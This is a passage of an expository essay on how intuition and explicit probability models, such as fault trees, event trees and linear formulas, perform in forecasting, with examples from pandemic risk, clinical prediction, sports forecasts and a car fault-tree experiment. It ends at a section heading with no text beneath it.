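# Intuition and explicit models in forecasting and in judging existential risk

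## How a tree of probabilities works and how it can mislead

Forecasting means putting probabilities on events whose outcome nobody yet knows. Forecasters can rely mostly on past frequencies when an event is common, but they need another method for rare, distant or unprecedented events, such as nuclear war or human extinction. One method is intuition, a judgement reached without steps the forecaster can state (its emotional form is usually called "gut feeling"). Another is an explicit model, a set of stated assumptions from which anyone can calculate the conclusion. Much of the disagreement about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, comes from differences in how far people trust each method.

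Suppose an expert wants to estimate the probability that laboratory work on influenza will start a pandemic next year. Some laboratories alter flu viruses to find out what makes them spread, which virologists call gain-of-function research. The expert may give an intuitive estimate, perhaps one in a million. Or she may list what would have to happen: a worker catches the altered virus, the infection gets past the laboratory's precautions, and it spreads across the world. She then estimates each step's probability and multiplies the estimates.

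Researchers have tried a version of this calculation and reached very different answers. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of where published estimates come from, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby on one side and Ron Fouchier on the other applied the same simple model to this risk. Their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million, because they used different inputs. People can interpret the same history of laboratory accidents in very different ways. Fouchier, for example, pointed out that safety standards generally rise, which makes old accident rates a doubtful guide. Multiplying the inputs together does not resolve such disagreements.

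Most explicit models depend on somebody's judgement. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least in part on opinion with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, and these included every source on artificial intelligence. Even with good data, a person has to choose the steps, decide which past cases count as similar, and judge at the end whether to believe the answer. So the practical choice is whether to use intuition once, on the whole question, or several times, on its parts. If a forecaster guesses at the parts, a critic can point to the guess she rejects. But it is not obvious that anyone judges the parts better than the whole, and errors in the parts compound. If the estimates for three steps are each ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high.

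### Fault trees, event trees and decision trees

Engineers have for decades used trees of this sort, called fault trees, to work back from a failure to the causes that could produce it. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system and works through a small example, a safety device that has to detect a hazard and then shut two valves. The failure is at the top of the tree, with "gates" below it. An AND gate means that everything beneath it must go wrong, while an OR gate means that any one thing is enough. In the example, the device fails if both detection paths fail or if both valves fail.

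By Jahanian's figures, each valve has a 0.00655 probability of being out of action. If the two fail independently, the probability that both are out is 0.00655 × 0.00655, or about 0.000043. The figure for the whole device is about 0.000045, so the valves account for nearly all the danger, and an engineer with money for one improvement knows to improve them. Perhaps the best argument for fault trees is that they show where the danger is concentrated, even when the total is unreliable.

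The valves may not fail independently, though. If both came from the same bad batch, learning that one has failed should make an engineer much more worried about the other. Suppose the second fails in one case in ten when the first has failed. The probability that both fail is then 0.00655 × 0.1, about fifteen times higher than if the failures were independent. That 0.1 is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened.

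An event tree runs the other way, forward from a first event through successive branches, each with a conditional probability. People confuse the two, according to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984), which recommends fault trees for finding and simplifying the ways a system can fail and event trees for following a sequence through time. The flu question suits an event tree. Call the laboratory infection A, the escape B and the worldwide spread C. The chain rule of probability is:

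P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With invented numbers of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand. The rule is exact even when the steps depend on each other, but people put the wrong numbers into the later factors. P(C given A and B) is the chance that a strain goes global once it has infected a trained worker and got past the precautions. Such a strain is probably better than average at infecting people, so using the chance for a typical flu strain makes the last factor too low. Critics found the same mistake in a calculation that made Donald Trump's 2016 nomination look nearly impossible.

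A chain of this kind is often the only way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, since each link may have precedents even if the end result has none. Beard and colleagues describe Martin Hellman's estimate of the probability of nuclear war resulting from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, which multiplies the probabilities of four events in sequence. They also note that Hellman openly selected his evidence so as not to seem alarmist, which means his inputs reflected a judgement about how the answer would look.

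A decision tree adds choices to a tree of probabilities. It shows the options, their possible outcomes, and the probability and value of each outcome, and is used to pick the best option. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose something close to this for policies against catastrophe. Their tree has two main branches, one where a government adopts the policy and one where it does not. Each divides again according to whether various risk factors occur, and the forecaster averages the probability of catastrophe over the sub-branches, weighting each by the chance of reaching it. The policy's worth is the difference between the two main branches, and dividing this by the policy's cost allows comparison with other policies. They insist on the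 absolute difference because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents far more expected harm than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

### What happens when something is missing

Whether an explicit model exaggerates or understates risk depends on what the modeller left out.

Suppose an accident needs two things to go wrong, the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.5 given the first. The tree gives a probability of 0.25. But if the accident also needs a third condition that nobody thought of, with probability 0.5 given the other two, the true probability is 0.125, half the tree's estimate.

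Suppose instead that no condition is missing, but there is a second, independent route to the same accident, also with probability 0.25. The accident is avoided only if neither route occurs, which has probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. The true probability of the accident is about 0.44, so the tree's estimate of 0.25 was too low. This calculation depends on the routes being independent. If they can never occur together, the total is 0.5, and if the second occurs only when the first does, the total stays at 0.25.

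A modeller can make both mistakes at once, forgetting a condition on the first route and missing the second route altogether. The true figure is then about 0.34, and the two errors partly offset each other. The original calculation is 0.5 × 0.5 in every case, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal either mistake.

An estimate from a chain of necessary steps can therefore be too low or too high. Adding steps lowers the product, so a reader who sees a long chain and a tiny number should ask how many other chains lead to the same outcome. If the chain is short and the number is large, the reader should ask what else would have to be true. One common fix is to add a branch labelled "everything else", but experiments on fault trees for a car that won't start found that people assign far too little probability to it.

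Forgetting an option causes a different kind of error. Suppose the flu laboratory compares running its experiment as planned, with an expected value of 10 in some agreed unit, and running it under stricter containment, with an expected value of 12. If those are the only two choices, it should pick the second. But if it could have answered the same scientific question with a harmless strain, for an expected value of 20, it gets 8 units less than it could have, even though every probability and value in the tree is correct. Better data on the first two options would not have helped. As long as the existing values are right, adding an option cannot lower the best available value, so the laboratory knows that value is at least 12. There is no such guaranteed minimum when the tree leaves out a condition or a route.

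How much a tree leaves out depends partly on where the modeller draws the boundary of the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates this with a telephone. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the analyst can study the instrument alone. If the complaint is static on the line, that approach will miss faults in the wiring outside. The handbook treats the choice of boundary as perhaps the most vital one in defining a system, and warns that because the decision follows from the model, a gross error in the model becomes a gross error in the decision. Intuition has blind spots too, since a person who never thought of the harmless strain will not have a feeling about it. But an experienced virologist who finds the tree's answer absurd may be reacting to a branch she cannot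 yet name, and it would be a mistake to overrule her just because her objection lacks a number.

### Why so few of these judgements ever meet a test

The usual test of someone's probabilities is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. A single day proves almost nothing, because only a run of cases can separate skill from luck. Vesely and colleagues similarly distinguish a good decision, which turned out well, from a correct decision, which the information available at the time supported. Someone who buys a share on sound evidence and loses money made a correct decision with a bad outcome.

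Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000 takes hundreds of comparable cases. Even if the true risk is 1 in 100, there is about a 5% chance that 300 trials pass without a single event. For existential risks, there are no comparable cases. Experts can practise on other questions, and Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training is enough to calibrate most people on uncertain facts. They reasonably complain that few of those who publish extinction estimates mention having done such training. But they also doubt that good calibration on ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented ones, and nobody has a way to test whether it does.

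Scoring rules can also reward forecasters for understating the risk of human extinction. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose the probability of human extinction by 2100 is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. There is a 90% chance that humanity survives, in which case the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.0001. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to calculate the scores. The forecaster who was right therefore never wins, and one who cares only about the score should always give a probability close to zero.

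Survival is weak evidence for choosing between the two views. It had probability 0.90 on one and 0.99 on the other, so a neutral observer who began with even odds would end at about 52 to 48 in favour of the optimist. The longer record on nuclear war has the same problem. If the risk had been 1% a year since 1945, the probability of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The evidence favours the lower rate by roughly two to one, which is useful but should not change many minds. Near misses can add some evidence. Beard and colleagues describe a suggestion by Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, that analysts count the disasters that nearly happened, since a short record will probably contain none of the rare events themselves.

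Some authors hold that our survival is misleading evidence as well as weak evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that past frequencies systematically understate catastrophes that destroy observers, because nobody is left to record them on the planets where they struck. Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that our being alive does not seem to rule out a universe in which the typical neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years and ours has been lucky.

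This seems too strong. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that we should reason from the evidence we have, however hard it would have been to have different evidence. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish whatever is in the pond, so the catch is no evidence of how many small ones there are. Survival is different, he argues, because a high rate of fatal disasters would have made it very unlikely that anyone was around this late. Our being here this late is therefore evidence of a low rate, much as a thousand tails in a row are evidence that a coin rarely lands heads.

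For natural hazards, the record is long enough to be useful. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but excluded and think the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000. Their method also avoids the problem of the missing branch, because it covers every natural cause at once, including those nobody has listed. They checked for the bias that worried Ćirković and colleagues and found it small, except in models where observers can appear only after a long and nearly fixed wait. Still, 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% a century, a risk that most people would find alarming and that the record cannot exclude at that level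 of confidence. Nor does the record limit the risk from nuclear or biological warfare, or from anything else our ancestors did not face.

For those newer risks, some forecasters have returned to trees to get feedback. Karger and colleagues want teams to build "conditional trees" whose early branches resolve within a few years, even though the catastrophe at the end is decades away, so that forecasters can earn a track record on those branches. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the technique with experts on the risk from AI. Forecasts of the last link, from the early events to the catastrophe, can't be checked against an outcome in time. The proposed substitute is Reciprocal Scoring, in which each team of proven forecasters predicts the median answer of another such team and learns within days how close it came. The score measures agreement between good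 forecasters, and Karger and colleagues concede that two teams can agree because they share the same misconception.

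## Formulas against expert judges, where outcomes are known

Psychologists have spent seventy years comparing intuition with explicit models on questions whose answers become known, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, drew attention to the comparison in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed studies of predictions about people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example of the kind of question these studies asked: how highly will the faculty rate someone who has just finished a PhD, given her score on a standard admissions test?

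A clinical prediction, in Meehl's sense, comes from an expert who looks over the information, perhaps talks to colleagues, and forms an overall judgement. A statistical prediction (later authors say "mechanical") comes from a fixed rule, usually an equation. *Feeling the Future* (Pham, Lee and Stephen, 2012) describes a well-known case in which a simple formula based on personality questionnaire scores distinguished neurotic from psychotic patients more accurately than clinicians who read the full results. Parole officers also did worse than a statistical model that used the same files.

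By 1996 there were 136 such comparisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) concluded that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the average advantage at only about 10% in studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. So an expert who ignores a good formula will often be about as accurate as the formula, but seldom more accurate.

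Meehl himself described the best case for ignoring a formula. It may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he broke his leg on Thursday should disregard the prediction. Experts sometimes know such facts, but they also make exceptions that turn out to be mistaken, and their record in these studies includes both kinds of exception.

### Why crude formulas do so well

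Regression, the usual way to build a formula, chooses the weight on each piece of information (each "cue") to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes called such formulas proper linear models and was more interested in improper ones, whose weights are chosen some other way. One of his examples takes two cues, how often a couple have sex and how often they argue, and subtracts the second from the first. As Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, all 12 unhappy couples in one set of data argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite. The formula was therefore right about 40 of the 42 couples, but the sample is small, and counting their arguments may make couples feel worse about their relationship.

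Some arithmetic shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two cues are unrelated to each other and on the same scale, and the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. Now give them equal weights. The correlation between the two formulas' scores (a measure of how closely they move together, with 1 as perfect agreement) is:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √2) = 3 / √10, or about 0.95

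Equal weighting therefore keeps about 95% of the best formula's correlation with the outcome. If the cues tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and school grades do, it keeps even more. But if the forecaster subtracts the second cue when it should be added, the correlation between the formulas drops to 1/√10, or about 0.32. Most of a formula's accuracy comes from choosing the right cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the forecast.

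This also helps explain why formulas with random weights could predict better than real judges, as Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The weights were random in size but not in direction. In the example above, a formula with the right directions does worst when it ignores the better cue altogether, and even then its correlation with the best formula is about 0.45.

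Human judges usually also know which direction each predictor points, but they lose to formulas mostly because they are inconsistent. A judge may give great weight to exam results in one application and hardly notice them in the next. In his 1972 paper Dawes also discussed "bootstrapping" models, which are formulas fitted to a judge's past predictions. Such a formula applies the judge's usual weights consistently, and it tends to be more accurate than she is. Suppose the consistent part of her judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, and her actual predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with that consistent part. If the remainder is pure noise, her predictions have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, with outcomes, while the formula's have a correlation of 0.5. If the remainder includes some relevant facts that the formula omits, such as a broken leg, she may close the gap.

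Another advantage of equal weights is that they can be set without a record of past outcomes. Dawes describes how they helped settle which bullet the Denver police should use. That advantage matters for rare events, where there is nothing to fit a regression to. But someone still has to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and on existential risk people dispute even that. Some strategists think larger nuclear arsenals make war less likely because they deter attack, while others think they make it more likely.

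### The Israeli army interviews

The studies that Meehl reviewed mostly tested intuition against formulas. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes stumbling on a way to use both. In 1955 the Israeli army asked him, then a 21-year-old lieutenant, to redesign its interviews for combat recruits. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for fifteen or twenty minutes and forming a general impression, but these impressions had proved nearly useless as predictions.

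Kahneman had read Meehl. He picked six traits that seemed relevant to combat, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions for each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. The interviewer had to score one trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next, and Kahneman planned to add up the scores. The interviewers hated this and complained that he was turning them into robots. As a concession, he told them to finish the six ratings, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give one more score from 1 to 5.

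A few months later he compared the scores with commanding officers' assessments of several hundred soldiers. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance far better than the old impressions had, though still imperfectly. To his surprise, the intuitive score given at the end did as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in his final formula.

How much the closing score added depends on how closely it followed the six ratings, which Kahneman's account leaves unclear. Suppose the sum of the ratings and the closing score each have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, averaging them raises the correlation with performance to about 0.35. If it is 0.9, the average reaches only about 0.31, and the closing score mostly repeats the ratings. The new procedure introduced both better questions and scoring before the overall judgement, so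 it is also unclear which of these improved the interviewers' intuition. Still, the same kind of interviewer produced a nearly worthless overall impression under the old procedure and a useful one under the new, which is a reason to make the overall judgement after the separate ones.

### Whether giving reasons makes forecasts worse

Using an explicit model requires a forecaster to give reasons, and some psychologists suspect that giving reasons can damage a good intuition. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and again in 1996. They told one group to analyse each game and list three reasons for the prediction, and the other to go with gut feeling and avoid analysis. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a statistical guide to tournament prediction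 contests, the gut-feeling group picked 70.4% of winners and the reasons group 65.2%. Both groups would have done better by picking the betting market's favourites, which won 78.1% of the time.

The groups differed by less than half a game in a round of eight. Everyone also predicted the same few games, so adding more people could not show whether the result would hold for other games. In a master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, Langbehn (2023) tried to replicate the advantage of gut feeling in sport and found no sign of it in five experiments. That should leave little confidence in the original finding.

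Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that predicting details first can harm a forecast. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, ran 19 experiments with 10,895 participants and 724 games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, became worse at picking the winner of some games. Kelly argues that thinking about details leads people to give weight to useless or redundant information. A news report by the Association for Psychological Science, *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, describes a similar pattern that Kwanho Suk and colleagues found in 1.9 billion sports bets. People who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting the winner than people who bet only on the result. Bettors choose which kind of bet to place, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but Suk's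 team also found the pattern in laboratory experiments.

This seems to contradict the army interviews, where answering detailed questions first seems to have helped. The difference may be that Kahneman chose traits he thought would each add new information about how a recruit would perform, whereas guessing the number of hits adds little to what a fan already knows about which team is stronger. If so, a forecaster who builds a tree and then gives an overall probability should worry about branches that are vivid but uninformative. She avoids this danger if she simply multiplies out the tree, but then she can't adjust for whatever the tree leaves out.

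None of this shows that gut feeling beats a formula in sport. A contributor to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used a published algorithm for every pick in a football prediction contest against fellow professors at the Wharton business school, and won.

### An experiment on trusting feelings

Pham and colleagues make the boldest case for gut feeling in forecasts whose outcomes are known. In most of their eight studies, they tried to change how much participants trusted their feelings, without telling anyone to forecast by feel. They asked some participants to describe two occasions when they had rightly trusted their feelings, which is easy, and others to describe ten, which is hard. People who struggle to think of ten tend to conclude that their feelings are not very trustworthy. All participants then made a forecast, supposedly for an unrelated study. In two of the studies,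 the researchers instead measured how much people generally trusted their feelings.

| Forecast | Participants | Correct, high trust in feelings | Correct, low trust in feelings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Democratic nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% | 63.9% |
| Box-office ranking of three films | 171 | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 (trust measured) | 104 | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Dow Jones index a week ahead | 135 | off by 480 points | off by 655 points |
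| College football championship | 306 | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Local weather in two days, first study | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Local weather in two days, second study (trust measured) | 116 | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather in two days, third study | 175 | 53.9% | 21.4% |

The football percentages cover only people with above-median knowledge of the sport. For everyone else, trusting their feelings made no useful difference. In the third weather study, the benefit also disappeared when people forecast two weeks ahead, or for Beijing or Melbourne. Pham and colleagues suggest that feelings summarise a great deal that people have unknowingly learned about their surroundings. If so, feelings should help only where a person has learned something relevant and the past is a guide to the outcome.

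The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than eight successes in a row would suggest. In three of the studies, participants predicted a single outcome with two possible answers. If trusting their feelings simply made people more likely to pick Barack Obama, they would have scored as better forecasters in the nomination study even if their feelings carried no information about the race. Pham and colleagues admit that the result might have been different at another point in the campaign. In the *American Idol* study, both groups did worse than a coin toss because the result was an upset.

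Some of the statistics also look wrong. The percentages in the first weather study fit only one pair of counts, 16 correct out of 34 people and 5 correct out of 18. Pham and colleagues report a probability below 0.02 of getting a difference this large by chance, but a standard comparison of two groups gives about 0.18. One can reproduce their figure only by treating the low-trust group's success rate as exactly known, although it is based on 18 people. The nomination result has the same problem. Its reported probability is just under 0.07, but the standard comparison gives about 0.19.

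The third weather study does not have this flaw. Its participants also lived in 46 states, so they were not all guessing at one outcome. It is the best evidence in the set, but independent replications are hard to find, and all eight studies mainly compare people who trust their feelings more with people who trust them less. The nearest thing to a formula is a rule that the weather in two days will be the same as today's. That rule would have been right 32.7% of the time in the first weather study, more often than the low-trust group and less often than the high-trust group, but only 14.5% of the time in the second.

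### When experience makes intuition reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to establish when to trust an expert's intuition. They came from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and military commanders whose hunches were often good. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict what happens, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An experienced firefighter meets both conditions, because fires follow physical laws and she soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who picks individual shares gets plenty of feedback but has few stable regularities to learn. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence in a judgement is not a reliable sign of its accuracy,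 so an expert cannot tell by introspection which of her hunches to trust.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and long-standing critic of Kahneman's view of intuition, thinks psychologists have been unfair to intuition. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* he argues that the familiar picture of intuition as quick and sloppy and reasoning as slow and careful comes largely from experiments on students doing tasks they had never seen before. In a study of experts, researchers showed experienced handball players a video of a match, froze it, and asked what they would do next. The players then had extra time to study the frozen image and could change their minds. Their first choice was usually better than the one they made after reflection. Novices gain from extra time because they do not yet have good intuitions to rely on.

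Gigerenzer thinks that intuitions often work through simple rules. For example, a fielder catches a high ball by fixing her gaze on it and adjusting her running speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant, often without knowing it, rather than by calculating the ball's path. He has long argued that such rules can do better than elaborate models under uncertainty, when nobody knows all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. A model with many adjustable parts will fit accidents in the past data as well as real patterns, and both will shape its forecasts. A rule with few adjustable parts is less likely to do this, though it may miss a real pattern. For the same reason, Dawes's equal weights can beat a regression fitted to too few cases.

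This is a good argument against giving a model thirty parameters when the data can support three, but a much weaker one for trusting a hunch about something unprecedented. The fielder's rule works because balls keep falling in the same way and she has had enough practice to learn it. Gigerenzer defines an intuition as a feeling based on long experience. He stresses that learning from experience requires feedback and that skill in one field does not carry over to others, so a tennis player with an excellent forehand may have poor instincts about investments. Kahneman agrees with him on this, and by Gigerenzer's definition a feeling about the probability of human extinction hardly counts as an intuition.

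Forecasts of that kind fail the feedback condition completely and usually fail the regularity condition too. Astronomers can calculate asteroid orbits, but the causes of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic change as weapons, governments and laboratory methods change. Forecasting tournaments provide practice with feedback, but only on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Formulas also lose much of their advantage, because the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed had many similar cases with known outcomes. Those studies are good evidence that people combine cues inconsistently, but not that a tree of guessed probabilities is more accurate than a single guess at the overall probability.

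But an expert may meet the conditions for some branches of a tree and not for others. For example, the virologist who doubts an estimate of the risk from altered flu strains has probably seen many spills, torn gloves and failed filters over twenty years, and learned within days whether anyone fell ill, so her sense of how often workers get infected deserves real weight. She has never seen an altered strain escape and spread around the world, so she has had no comparable training for judging that branch, however sure she is.

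## The car that will not start: what people leave out of a fault tree

A virologist may judge every branch of a fault tree well and still get a bad answer because a branch is missing. An "everything else" branch protects her only if she can judge how much belongs in it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people make this judgment, using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They asked participants to think of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many each branch would account for.

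The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw this tree, while others saw a pruned version without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief (such as vandalism). The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything. Students with the pruned tree should therefore have counted ignition faults, for example, under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

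| Share of starting failures (%) | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 10.8 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 24.8 | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
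| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 2.5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *Catch-all needed to match the full tree* | | *46.8* | | *44.1* |
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 13 | 16 |

The pruned-tree group put 14.0% in the catch-all, but needed to put 46.8% there to match the students who saw the full tree. Another 26 students saw a tree without the branches for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. They put 22.7% in the catch-all and needed 61.1% to match.

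Even the catch-all's rise from 7.8% to 14.0% may not mean that students thought about what was missing. Their answers had to add up to 100%, so the remaining branches had to grow. If they had forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the others in proportion, they would have given 43.2% to the battery, 31.6% to fuel, 12.4% to other engine problems and 12.8% to the catch-all. Their actual answers were within about a percentage point of these figures.

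The mechanics did better. Their catch-all would have been 9.7% if they had simply scaled it up in proportion. They gave 21.5%, which is about a third of the way from there to the 44.1% they needed. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, although with so few mechanics the difference could partly be luck. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), a later set of four experiments, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

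All these comparisons use other people's answers about the full tree as the standard, so the results show inconsistency, not how far anyone was from the true breakdown rates. A second study by the same team found that pruning the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely starting failures were overall, which is more worrying for anyone estimating a risk.

People's estimates also depend on how a tree groups its causes. When the researchers split one set of problems into two branches, for example by separating the distribution system from the rest of the ignition system, participants attributed about 30% more failures to those problems. They gave a branch about the same weight whether they saw only its name or the full detail beneath it.

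### Why the missing causes disappear

People may fail to think of causes that the tree omits, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They may also think of a cause but put it under another heading, which is a problem of ambiguity. For example, a bad cable between the battery and the starter motor could count as a fault in the starting system, but someone whose tree has no such branch could reasonably put it under "battery". Or people may trust whoever drew the tree. A competent author would name the main causes, so a reader might sensibly conclude that anything left over is minor. If this last explanation, credibility, is right, the small share people give the catch-all may not be a mistake.

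Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made things worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in the catch-all.

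The 46.8% target is probably too strict for the students, since some of the missing causes could legitimately go under the remaining headings. This ambiguity does not explain why people with a pruned tree thought starting failures were rarer overall, because moving a cause to another heading does not make it less common. Availability explains both results. The finding on credibility is more limited, since readers may trust an official safety study by engineers more than a diagram from a psychologist.

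### Why a longer description seems more probable

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such effects. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability that hypothesis H is true, and not its alternative A, is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Listing the components of H, or "unpacking" it, tends to increase its support. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more probable than a death from "natural causes", although these are the same event.

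If the catch-all branch has a support of 1 and the named branches have a total support of 9, the catch-all gets a probability of 1/10. If someone replaces it with three named causes, each with a support of 1, together they get 3/12, or a quarter. The probability is two and a half times higher, although the cars are the same. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability, so adding detail to the named branches could make the catch-all look even smaller, although extra detail did little in the car experiment.

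Perhaps people treat a longer description as a hint, assuming that the questioner mentioned cancer for a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. That digit is not a hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Professional experience does not remove the effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors from large international accounting firms read about a client and judged how likely various events were. The judged likelihood of one hypothesis more than doubled when it was divided into four that together meant the same thing. The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability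 and Evidence Judgment* that the sum is sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

A forecaster can't use support theory to decide which description to trust. In the car experiment, people probably judged better with the full tree, because it reminded them of real and common faults. But a long list can also make a small risk seem larger. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by going through all the unlikely ways it could escape. The audience may leave more worried because they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. Similarly, someone who estimates the risk of human extinction by adding up the risks from twenty scenarios will probably get a higher answer than someone who estimates it as a whole, even if both know the same facts.

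Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so it may understate the problem for one-off events. A forecaster would find it much harder to imagine 100 repetitions of the next century than 100 delayed trips.

### Options that nobody thinks of

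People also leave out actions they could take. Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, led six years of research on what people do before they choose between options. In one task, his group asked participants for ways to solve a university's parking shortage. The possible answers included building a multi-storey car park, rescheduling classes, and impractical ideas such as giving everyone wings.

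Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, reports that a typical participant thought of two or three actions worth taking when there were 30 to 40 to consider. When asked how many good ones they had missed, participants guessed between 2.5 and 5 on average. So they believed they had found 30% to 55% of the good actions, when they had found 5% to 10%.

Counting missed actions can exaggerate the harm. The group's list had separate entries for building a car park above ground and building one below ground, and a university that overlooks one of them may lose little. As with the flu laboratory that never considered a harmless strain, the harm from missing an option depends on how much better it is than the best option already in the tree. But Gettys also scored the quality of people's ideas, and participants rarely thought of the best ones. The results changed little when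 he used different people's ratings of the actions.

Gettys's group found the same pattern when people had to list possible explanations, including explanations for defects in a car. The correct explanation was on people's lists only about half the time, and they were much too confident that their lists were complete. Experts did no better in the two studies that included them. Gettys thinks people don't notice what is missing because the same memory failure that kept an idea off the list keeps them from thinking of it when they check the list.

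This is a reason to distrust the sense that a fault tree is complete, but not a reason to prefer intuition. Someone who judges the question as a whole relies on the same memory, and may never write down a list that a colleague could add to.

### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

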